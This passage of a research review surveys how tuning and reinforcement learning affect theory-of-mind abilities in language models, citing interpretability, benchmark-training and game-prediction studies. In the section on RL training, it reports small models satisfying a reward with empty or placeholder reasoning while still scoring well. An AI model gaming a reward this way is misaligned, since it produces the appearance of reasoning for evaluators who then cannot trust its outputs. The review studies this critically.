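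The tuned Qwen2.5 7B shows why swaps are better evidence than probes. At the token naming the colour, a probe could distinguish perfectly between colours from the clause about belief and colours from the clause about reality. But the part of the activations there that controlled the answer didn't distinguish between them. A probe can therefore detect information in a place where the model doesn't use it to choose an answer.

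The search used for swaps may find directions that change the answer when altered but that the model doesn't normally rely on. The researchers checked for this by deleting the router from ordinary runs. In the base OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell from 96% to zero on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Deleting a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the base model normally uses these directions.

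(The arrangement is not special to minds. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that one router also serves paintings, the past and hypothetical situations, which fits the finding of Sahin and colleagues that the same attention heads track outdated beliefs and outdated photographs.)

### The same components before and after tuning

Qwen2.5 7B is the one model for which Steele and his co-authors report these measurements in both base and tuned versions.

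| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Belief questions right before any swap | 82% | 93% |
| Reality questions right before any swap | 98% | 99% |
| Slot's effect on the other kind of question, relative to its own | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Questions switched by the correct router | 100% | 100% |
| Relative effect of the wrong router, in each direction | 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.09 and 0.20 |

Similar figures could come from different internal mechanisms, so the researchers also compared the directions themselves. The tuned model's slot matched the base model's as closely as slots from repeated searches on a single model matched each other, so any change from tuning was too small for the method to detect. They conclude that tuning "changes what is elicited, not what is represented" for first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world.

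That is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of models. The base and tuned 7B models each reached the researchers' accuracy thresholds on only one of five samples of items, although the slot's behaviour was stable across all five. The researchers directly compared directions only for the slot. Both versions have working routers, but the wrong router had a somewhat larger effect in the tuned one, so tuning may have altered the routers slightly.

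The clearest sign of a change comes from beliefs that the model has to infer. In the painting stories from the prompting experiments, Carol sees one painter and misses the other, and the text never says what colour she thinks the cup is. The base Qwen2.5 7B's answers already depended on what she saw, changing in 99% of cases when the researchers changed which painter she saw. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a clause about who saw what never changed the base model's answer.

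The researchers then searched for one set of directions that controlled answers about stated beliefs and another that controlled answers about inferred beliefs, and tested each set on questions about the other kind of belief. A value of 1 means that a set worked equally well on both kinds.

| Model | From stated to inferred beliefs | From inferred to stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.74 | 0.79 |
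| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The values for the base models in this test ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In tuned Qwen, the directions found from inferred beliefs still controlled stated beliefs, but those found from stated beliefs lost about half their effect on inferred beliefs. Steele and his co-authors suggest that tuning made the model better at working out beliefs from what characters could see, and that this added a new part to its representation of inferred beliefs. Both sets of directions would include the old part, but only those found from inferred beliefs would include the new one.

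The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't describe tuning in general, because the tuned OLMo 2 7B was nearly symmetric. The researchers didn't run this test on the base OLMo 2, so it isn't known whether tuning changed anything in that model. Each value also comes from only 72 test items.

This uncertainty matters because inferring a belief from what somebody saw is much closer to theory of mind than storing a colour stated in the text. By changing the story, the experiment showed that the inference happens, but it did not find where in the network it happens. Tuning could have improved the inference without changing the slot that holds its result.

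### What probes recover by size

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used probes on stories like Noor's to compare a much wider range of base and tuned models. Their 12 models included base and chat versions of Llama 2 at three sizes, and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model before and after supervised fine-tuning.

In almost every model, Bortoletto and colleagues could use probes to detect whether a statement was true. Accuracy was 95% even in the smallest Pythia, which has 70 million parameters. The character's belief was harder to recover, but tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and 26 in the tuned Pythia model. The gains were smaller when the researchers compared the best layer of each Llama 2 model with the best layer of its chat version, and they shrank as the models got larger.

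| Llama 2 size | Gain in best probe accuracy from tuning (points) | Base model's answers: both versions right (%) | Chat model's answers: both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 20.0 | 44 | 55 |
| 13B | 11.2 | 35 | 47 |
| 70B | 5.0 | 78 | 56 |

The last two columns show how often the models themselves answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

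Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the probes were not just memorising stories. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on Llama 2 13B but only about 60% on Pythia 12B, and the researchers attribute the gap to Llama 2 being pretrained on nearly seven times as much text.

Some of the 20-point gain may reflect when the small model infers other people's beliefs rather than whether it can, so the gain may overstate how much tuning improves the model's representation of those beliefs. The gain seems to conflict with the unchanged slot in Qwen, but the two experiments put base models in different situations. Steele and his co-authors gave them worked examples before comparing belief with reality, which gave some indication of the task. In the probing experiment, the text ended with a statement about the pitcher. Continuing that text hardly requires a base model to work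 out at that point whether Noor would agree, whereas a chat model has been trained to respond to what it has just read. Probing the base models again after a few worked examples of judging such statements would show how much of the gain remains.

The answers also didn't follow the probes. At 70 billion parameters, the character's belief was slightly easier to read from the chat model, yet the base model did much better on the questions. (The 7B base model's 44% probably means nothing. It scored exactly 44% on every part of three different tasks, as a model might if it always chose the same option.)

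Bortoletto and colleagues then tried to improve the answers by steering. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect beliefs, and added a multiple of that average while the model was answering. This raised the 70B base model's score from 78% to 95% and its chat version's from 56% to 89%. The added vector was the same for every story, so it couldn't supply information about what a particular character had seen. The model must already have had that information without fully using it. At 13 billion parameters, though, steering raised the base model's score only from 35% to 66%, and the chat version's from 47% to 91%. At that size, tuning seems to have left the model with more unused information, or at least more that this kind of vector can help it use.

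In both base and chat models, adding ten random tokens before the statement generally made the character's belief harder to recover, while the probes for what was true stayed accurate. If tuning made the representation of belief more robust, the improvement was too small to prevent this.

### The precedent from tracking objects

There is stronger evidence outside theory of mind that tuning improves existing mechanisms. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models track which object is in which box. The model reads what each of seven boxes contains, such as the apple in box F and the computer in box Q, then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

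Researchers compared the original LLaMA 7B with three tuned versions of it. In the base model, they identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that could do the task on its own. They tested this by replacing the output of every other head with its average, which removes any information that head contributes about the particular text. They then repeated the test on the tuned models, keeping the same 72 heads.

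| Model | Tuned on | Whole model (% correct) | The base model's 72 heads alone (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, adjusting few parameters | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, adjusting all parameters | 82 | 72 |

The base model's circuit accounted for 97% of the conversational model's performance and nearly 90% of the arithmetic models', while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The circuit's heads also did the same jobs as in the base model. Some passed along the right object's position in the list, and others used that position to fetch the object's name.

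Tuning on arithmetic enlarged the circuit. The circuits that the researchers found in the two arithmetic models had 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus others that did the same kinds of work. When they copied the output of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into the base model, the base model performed as well as the tuned one. This suggests that the two models store the information in related ways.

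The model tuned on conversations hardly improved at tracking beliefs, which is surprising if one expects dialogue to matter most. Its circuit may have stayed largely intact because this kind of tuning barely affected the ability. The models tuned on arithmetic are more informative because they improved a lot and still kept most of the old mechanism.

Whether this carries over to belief depends on how much tracking beliefs has in common with tracking boxes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that the two have a good deal in common in Llama 3 70B Instruct. In one of their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, then uses these marks to look up the answer when asked what a character believes.

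In one experiment, the researchers copied activations into a story whose answer was "coffee" from a second story whose answer was "tea". The model answered "tea" when they copied from late layers, but when they copied from middle layers it answered "beer", the other drink in the original story. The middle layers must therefore have carried the answer's position rather than its name, much as in the box task.

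But the box task has no equivalent of the next step, in which the story says that one character can see what another is doing, and the model retrieves information about the observed character and uses it to update what the observer believes. So the precedent is good evidence that tuning preserves the bookkeeping, but much weaker evidence about the part that depends on who saw what. All the models in the belief study were tuned, so it can't show when either part formed.

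Research on other abilities shows that tuning can change some internal mechanisms while leaving others nearly intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Maps of where Llama 3.1 8B handled simple facts correlated at 0.98 or more between the base and tuned versions, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed, and the base model's version of it worked poorly in the tuned model.

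Developers deliberately train models to refuse, but few are known to train them to track what characters have seen. Belief tracking is therefore more likely to resemble factual knowledge than refusal, and the slot in Qwen also behaves like factual knowledge. Even for facts, however, Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, while activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning had added new representations in the same places.

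### How much this supports the elicitation view

For first-order beliefs that the text states, the internal evidence favours the view that tuning elicits an ability learned in pretraining. Base models already have a working slot and router, and in Qwen, tuning causes no detectable change in the slot.

The case is weaker for inferred beliefs. Base models infer them, but the asymmetry in tuned Qwen and the large probe gains in small Llama 2 models suggest that tuning may strengthen the inference. For second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about beliefs, there is no matched comparison of base and tuned models. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B reuses its ordinary slot for them and the base 14B model has a separate router, but these are different parts of different models.

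Neither method can show why a model fails to use a mechanism it has. Interventions work best on items that a model already answers correctly, so they mostly help explain its successes, while the disagreement about tuning is largely about the base model's failures. Two models could share all the components that researchers have found but differ in when they use them, which some people would call a difference in ability.

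The other large gap in the evidence is model size. Steele and his co-authors intervened only in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their matched pair is at 7 billion. Bortoletto and colleagues probed models of up to 70 billion, but probes show what can be read from a model rather than how it computes an answer. Researchers have intervened in models larger than 14 billion, including Llama 3.1 405B Instruct in the study of lookbacks and Qwen3 32B in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026). But the first study had no base models for comparison, and Qwen3 32B has no public base version. The shrinking probe gains in Llama 2 suggest that tuning might matter even less in larger models. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its post-training did not include the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that developers now use, which could change a model's internals more.

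## What reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks teaches

In the work considered so far, developers trained models to be general assistants, and researchers looked for side effects on belief tests. Several groups have instead trained models on the belief questions themselves, which tests more directly whether post-training can teach the ability. If a model has learned to work out what people believe, and not just the patterns in one dataset's stories, it should improve on many kinds of belief questions, including kinds it never saw in training.

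These groups all started from tuned models, mostly small versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct, so their results show what further training adds to an assistant rather than to a base model.

### Right answers with little reasoning

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 were in the style of Hi-ToM, a dataset of computer-generated stories in which people enter and leave rooms and move objects. Hi-ToM questions can nest up to four beliefs, but those in the training set nested at most three. The other 1,200 questions came from ExploreToM, whose developers used a search program to find stories that models get wrong.

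The researchers trained each model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the correct answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward for a correct answer in the required format. The table shows accuracy on questions with four nested beliefs and on ToMi, an older dataset that was not in the training set.

| Model size | Four beliefs: untrained (%) | RL (%) | SFT (%) | ToMi: untrained (%) | RL (%) | SFT (%) |
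|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 86 | 88 | 29 | 54 | 78 |
| 1.5B | 25 | 89 | 86 | 54 | 76 | 76 |
| 3B | 28 | 88 | 93 | 48 | 80 | 80 |
| 7B | 29 | 83 | 94 | 55 | 74 | 81 |

A model with half a billion parameters apparently outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 46% on the four-belief questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually matched or beat reinforcement learning (RL), although it never rewarded a model for reasoning.

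The models' written reasoning gives a reason to be suspicious of their higher scores. In the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, RL led to what Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%. In one example, the 0.5B model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave an answer. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so it didn't penalize empty reasoning. The 7B models kept writing at length, and one of them tracked fairly coherently who had seen what.

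Lu and colleagues conclude that a model may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anybody's mental state. They also suggest that pretraining might have supplied reasoning skills that SFT then activated. SFT on only 800 questions brought the 0.5B model to 80% on questions with four nested beliefs. That result is more plausible if SFT drew out an existing skill or taught a simple rule than if it built recursive reasoning from nothing.

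### Gains that stayed within each dataset

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested for transfer more thoroughly. They used RL to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on each of the seven possible combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, with 900 training questions from each dataset. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what others say.

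They tested every copy on 600 questions from OpenToM, a dataset of longer stories that none of the copies had trained on. They also used a new type of question, which asks for a list of the people in a FANToM conversation who know a given fact or could answer a question about it.

| Trained on | ExploreToM (%) | FANToM (%) | Hi-ToM (%) | OpenToM (%) | FANToM lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompted to reason step by step) | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
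| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | 91.5 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 85.1 | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.1 | 92.0 | 81.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on a single dataset raised the score on that dataset by 28 to 65 points. On OpenToM, all seven trained copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as the untrained model. Each of those scores has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the study could have missed a small gain but not one of 20 points.

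The lists are even better evidence, because they concern the same conversations. The copy trained on FANToM answered 91.5% of its two-option questions correctly but was no better than the untrained model at listing who knew what. If it had learned to keep track of what each person knew, it should have been able to use that for both. (The untrained model's 27% on the two-option questions is well below guessing, so part of the gain may have come from correcting a consistent bias.)

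After training, accuracy on Hi-ToM also rose with the number of nested beliefs, although reasoning about minds should get harder as the nesting deepens. Before training, the model got 66% of questions about one belief right and 34% of those about four. After training on one to three nested beliefs, it got 73% right for one belief, 78% for two, 87% for three and 94% for four, even though its training included no questions about four. Sarangi and Salam inferred that the model had found some regularity in the stories that works best on the deepest questions.

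### Auditing the datasets for shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a regularity in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. On Hi-ToM, a rule that answers with the object's location at the moment one particular character leaves the room is right 95% of the time, and 99% of the time on questions with three or four nested beliefs.

A story from Lu and colleagues shows how this can happen. Five people are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves, then the others leave one at a time, and some of them move the tomato before they go. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, and a model can find it by looking up where the tomato was when Ella left.

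Zhong and colleagues found this kind of rule with a two-part audit. First, they gave a language model sample questions and answers and asked it to propose rules that might work without reasoning about minds. They wrote each rule as a short program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. Second, they measured how well surface features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story, predicted whether the option was correct.

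Four of the eight datasets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask which room somebody will look in or has in mind, and naming the only room in the story is right 98% of the time. The case against ToMi is weaker, because the rules Zhong and colleagues list for it cover questions about where an object really is or where it was at the beginning. Naming the last or first container is the correct way to answer those questions.

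All the training data in the two earlier studies therefore came from datasets that failed the audit. Zhong and colleagues also trained the 7B model on one such dataset, ExploreToM. Its score on ExploreToM rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%, whether they used SFT or RL. Sarangi and Salam's copy trained on ExploreToM shows a similar drop on Hi-ToM.

### Training on the datasets that passed

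Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four datasets that passed, including OpenToM and ToMATO, a set of conversations between role-playing language models. They compared SFT on answers alone, RL with written reasoning, and RL requiring an immediate answer. The table omits the last method because they did not report its results on the transfer tests.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained 7B (%) | SFT (%) | RL with reasoning (%) |
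|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM, first-order only | OpenToM, second-order | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| ToMATO, first-order only | ToMATO, second-order | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

RL with reasoning scored highest in every row. Without written reasoning, RL reached 78.7% on OpenToM, less than SFT, so RL alone doesn't explain the advantage. When Zhong and colleagues trained on all of OpenToM, SFT and RL with reasoning both got 95% of first-order questions right, but RL with reasoning scored 10 points higher on second-order ones.

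They also changed a detail in each story that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, this change lowered accuracy by 17 points for the model trained with SFT, but by only 8 for the model trained with RL and reasoning. This suggests that the RL model relied more on the events that determine the answer, though its 8-point drop means it may still have used shortcuts that the audit missed.

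The evidence for transfer is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The large gains were on second-order questions from the same dataset as the training questions. Transfer from OpenToM to ToMATO, which contains substantially different material, produced a gain of only 2.9 points. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because that dataset failed the audit, and a model can score 87% on it with two simple rules.

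The comparison also lacks a model trained by SFT on written reasoning. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025) included one in *TimeHC-RL*. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on five social-reasoning datasets and tested it on three others. The untrained model averaged 55%, SFT on another model's reasoning lowered this to 50%, and ordinary RL with reasoning raised it to 58%. Their version of RL, which also rewarded attention to the order of events, reached 65%. These results support the advantage of RL, but three of the five training datasets failed the later audit, and the test sets were tiny, with only 50 questions from ToMATO.

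### Why the findings differ

Sarangi and Salam found no transfer and Zhong and colleagues found some, but both studies used Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, so model size can't explain the difference. The quality of the training data is a better explanation. If a model can get nearly every reward by following a rule about exits, training does little to teach it anything else, and that rule is useless on OpenToM.

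Data quality also helps explain why Lu and colleagues found SFT as good as RL. When Zhong and colleagues trained on ExploreToM, their own ranking reversed, with SFT scoring 95.8% and RL with reasoning 94.3%. A model can apply a simple rule without writing out its reasoning, and writing it out gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

The training settings also differed, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to a model. Lu and colleagues set it 20 times higher for SFT than for RL, and Zhong and colleagues reversed that ratio. These choices may have contributed to the opposite rankings, but they don't prove that either comparison was unfair, because the best rate varies by method. Zhong and colleagues' learning rate for RL was also 40 times Sarangi and Salam's, and they used about three times as many questions from OpenToM as Sarangi and Salam took from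 each dataset. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on equal numbers of questions from Hi-ToM and OpenToM, with the same settings, and test both on ToMATO.

Size seems to affect how much a model learns from a reward for answers alone. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3 models on 700 questions that experts wrote to resist shortcuts. One reward covered only the answer and its format, while another also covered the quality and length of the reasoning. Across eight benchmarks, the fuller reward raised the 8B model's average from 59% to 73% and the 4B model's from 58% to 69%. The simpler reward produced about four-fifths of that gain in the 8B model but only half in the 4B model. This fits the reasoning collapse that Lu and colleagues saw in small models.

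The gains also depended heavily on the test. On six benchmarks that Wu and colleagues hadn't used for training, the 8B model's changes ranged from almost nothing to 35 points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before (%) | After, with the fuller reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Predicting behaviour from what someone knows | 62 | 97 |
| MotiveBench | Motives | 69 | 88 |
| Hi-ToM | Nested beliefs | 55 | 71 |
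| EmoBench | Emotions | 59 | 70 |
| TactfulToM | White lies | 47 | 51 |
| SocialIQA | Everyday social reasoning | 77 | 78 |

The size of the gain on MotiveBench also depends on the baseline. The untrained 8B model did better there with its reasoning turned off, scoring 79%, and measuring from that score removes more than half of the apparent gain. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL on social questions never transfers. They are also too uneven to suggest that the model acquired one general ability that all the benchmarks measure.

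### A new ability or more reliable use of an old one

Transfer to untrained tasks would show that a model had learned something general, but not that the ability was new, because training might have made the model use an existing ability more often.

In the reinforcement learning method that Lu and colleagues used, the model writes 16 responses to each question, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 are wrong in the same way, none has an above-average reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. Training therefore has to start from correct answers that the model already gives occasionally, although many small steps could eventually lead to behaviour that the original model would almost never produce.

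Researchers disagree about how far those steps go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with many. This suggests that RL made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can add new solutions, and the mathematics results from applying RL early in pretraining also suggest that it can.

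None of the studies that trained models on belief questions reports this comparison, which would be difficult with their tests because repeated guessing would usually succeed. On a question with two options, a model that guesses eight times has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.5^8). Hi-ToM offers 15 options, but 64 guesses would still include the right answer 99% of the time. A useful comparison would need open-ended answers or a check that the reasoning behind each correct answer was sound.

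Hou and colleagues came closest when they sampled eight answers per question from the untrained model and took the most common one. Average accuracy went from 50% to 49%, so voting could not replace training. But voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common. If the model gave the right answer twice in eight attempts, voting would discard it, whereas RL could make it more frequent.

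Another control is to give the untrained model a strong prompt. In Sarangi and Salam's experiments, the untrained model scored 29.6% on the FANToM lists when it wasn't asked to reason step by step, and all seven trained copies scored at least 11 points higher. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step raised its score to 43%, which accounts for nearly all of the apparent transfer to this unfamiliar task.

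Zhong and colleagues also tried two elaborate prompting methods on the 7B model without RL training. One rewrites the story to include only what the character knows, and the other generates hypotheses about the character's mental state and scores them against the evidence. The model scored 50% and 57% on OpenToM with these methods, compared with 89% after RL, so they can't explain the gain on the training dataset. The researchers didn't report results for these methods on ToMATO, where a better prompt could easily match the 2.9-point transfer gain from RL.

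Wu and colleagues raised GPT-5's SimpleToM score from 74% to 99% without any training by adding a cue about the character's mental state to the prompt. The smaller 8B model's improvement on the same test may likewise reflect a learned habit of considering what the character knows before predicting what the character will do. Giving the untrained 8B model the same cue would help settle this.

Zhong and colleagues mention that the base versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B reached the same accuracy as the instruct versions after longer training. If so, instruction tuning saved training time but was not necessary for these gains. They give no separate scores for the base models, so it is unclear whether those models also matched the instruct versions on unfamiliar datasets.

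## Whether tuning makes models worse at predicting people

A belief test has a right answer. If David didn't see the wine being moved from the garage, the right word is "garage", although about one attentive adult in six gets such passages wrong. Predicting what people actually do requires expecting them to make mistakes, hold grudges and turn down money. A model could therefore get better at belief tests and worse at predicting people. Trott, Taylor and colleagues found no significant effect of tuning on how closely models matched people's answers to the false-belief passages, but those short stories give people little chance to behave unexpectedly.

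Games give them more. In March 2026, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 matched pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. (Eilam Shapira, the first author, is not the Shapira whose team altered Kosinski's stories.)

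### The games and the scoring

Three of the four kinds of game come from a collection described in *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024). The fourth consists of two classic games that people played for ten rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

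| Game | What the person decides | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of a sum of money | 1,788 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy from a seller who may be lying about quality | 3,180 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or deal with somebody else | 1,182 |
| Repeated matrix games | Which of two moves to make | 3,900 |

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role and the history of the game, ending the text just before the decision. They took the model's probabilities for each possible decision as the next word and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people did, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. A correlation of zero means the probabilities did not track people's choices. A negative correlation means people tended to accept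 more often when the model gave acceptance a lower probability. The model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

The people in these games played against language models. In the three games from *GLEE*, participants recruited online faced Gemini 1.5 Flash under a name such as Alice, and nobody told them it was a model. In the matrix games, participants faced strategies taken from GPT-4 and knew that their opponent might be artificial. People's real decisions were therefore reactions to a tuned model's offers and moves. People might bargain differently with each other, and the study doesn't test whether base models would predict that bargaining equally well.

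### One bargaining decision

In a sample game from *GLEE*, two language models play Alice and Bob, who have ten rounds to divide $1,000. The money keeps its value for Alice but loses 10% a round for Bob. Alice first offers Bob $100. Bob refuses and proposes $500 each, and Alice accepts.

Suppose instead that Alice refuses the even split and offers $300, and that Bob is a person. He can take the $300 or propose an even split again. If Alice agreed next round, his $500 would be worth $450 in this round's money. Assuming he would get nothing if she refused again, proposing the split would earn him more on average only if the chance of her agreeing were above 300/450, or two in three. She has just turned down the same proposal, so taking the $300 looks sensible. But she also began by offering him a tenth of the money, and he may be annoyed enough to refuse.

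The sum would be the same if Alice had opened with $300. A model that considered only the latest offer would make the same prediction in both games, but predicting Bob well requires judging how the earlier offers affected him. Those offers seem to matter to people. In the *GLEE* data, the correlation between Alice's first offer and her final payoff was 0.63 when a person played Bob against a language model, but only 0.18 when a language model played Bob against a person.

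Suppose that a base model gives "accept" a probability of 0.27 and "reject" 0.63, while its tuned version gives them 0.72 and 0.18 (these numbers are invented). Rescaling each pair to sum to 1 makes the predicted chance of acceptance 0.27/0.90 = 0.30 for the base model and 0.72/0.90 = 0.80 for the tuned one. If Bob refuses, the base model's prediction was closer. But an error like this doesn't necessarily lower the tuned model's correlation with people's choices, which depends on whether its probabilities rise and fall with those choices. If it gave 0.95 wherever people accepted and 0.80 wherever they refused, the correlation would still be perfect.

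### Where base models won and where they lost

The researchers also tested the models on choices with no history, namely single rounds of simple matrix games and choices between two lotteries. The table also includes the first rounds of the longer games, which they analysed separately.

| Setting | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
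| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The first four rows include only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in each of four kinds of long game). Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. Without these rules, base models still won, by 380 to 100, but their advantage fell from nearly 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

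Prompt format explains part of the lead. Each model had received the format that matched its training, plain text for base models and a chat template for tuned ones. When both got plain text, the base models' lead fell to 5 to 1, and when both got the chat template, it was 5.3 to 1. The second result is stronger evidence of the base models' advantage because they have no training in using that template.

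A more serious worry is that the prompt put the model in the player's position, so a tuned model might have answered with what it would do itself even if it could predict what a person would do. The researchers therefore tried a version that explicitly asked what a participant had decided. With that version, base models predicted decisions in the bargaining and negotiation games better than tuned models in 105 comparisons and worse in 3. Across ten versions of the prompt, including ones that described the player as selfish, fair-minded or guided by gut feeling, base models did better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons in those two games.

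The correlations below measure how good the predictions were, which the win counts don't. They cover three pairs of models whose belief scores or internal mechanisms other researchers have studied, with the base model's figure first.

| Pair | Bargaining | Persuasion | Negotiation | Repeated matrix games | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.22, −0.25 | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.30, −0.12 | 0.47, 0.21 | 0.67, 0.71 |
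| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41, −0.10 | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.26, −0.03 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.75, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, −0.03 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.35, −0.02 | 0.41, −0.15 | 0.19, 0.67 |

The base models predicted people's decisions better than their tuned versions did, but not especially well. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in those decisions. The tuned models' correlations in bargaining, which are around zero or below, are more surprising. Overconfidence alone wouldn't produce them. These models assigned their higher probabilities to the wrong decisions about as often as to the right ones.

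The base models' lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The paper's significance tests assume that the pairs are independent, but 32 of the 120 come from the Qwen family and all were tested on the same human decisions. The reported p-values (below 10^-40 for the main result) are therefore far too small. But the base models' lead appeared in families from many developers, which is better evidence than the p-values.

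### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from the social sciences between normative theories, which describe how people should act, and descriptive theories, which describe how they do act. They think preference training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that raters approve of, such as fairness and cooperation. This makes the predictions more accurate where people behave much as a normative theory says they should, and less accurate where people bluff or retaliate.

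There is a standard formula for the pull. When developers train a model to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from where it started, the ideal result is

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the original probability of a response, r(x) is its reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose a base model gives acceptance a probability of 0.40, and r/β is 1.5 higher for accepting than for refusing. The odds of acceptance are then multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the probability becomes 0.75.

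This can't be the whole explanation if approval favours acceptance equally in every situation. All the probabilities would then rise but stay in the same order, and the correlation with people's choices would usually fall only a little. For it to fall to zero, tuning would have to raise acceptance most in the situations where people are likely to refuse. That is plausible, since raters might like a calm reply to an insulting offer, but nobody has shown that it happened. The study also treats post-training as a single step, so we can't tell from it whether preference training caused the drop.

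The best evidence for the account is that tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models did in one-shot games and lotteries. If tuning had simply damaged the models, the tuned ones should have done worse there too. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Tuned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and base models' at 0.28.

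These reversals are less secure than the main result. In the paper's results for individual pairs, every model's correlation with people's one-shot choices was between −0.13 and 0.16, so the tuned models were mostly outperforming untuned models that also predicted poorly. In the first rounds of the longer games, the tuned models' lead was statistically significant only in bargaining. Their lead on the lotteries is more meaningful because predictions there were much better, often with correlations above 0.6. But in all five Qwen pairs with 32 billion parameters or more, the untuned model predicted lottery choices better.

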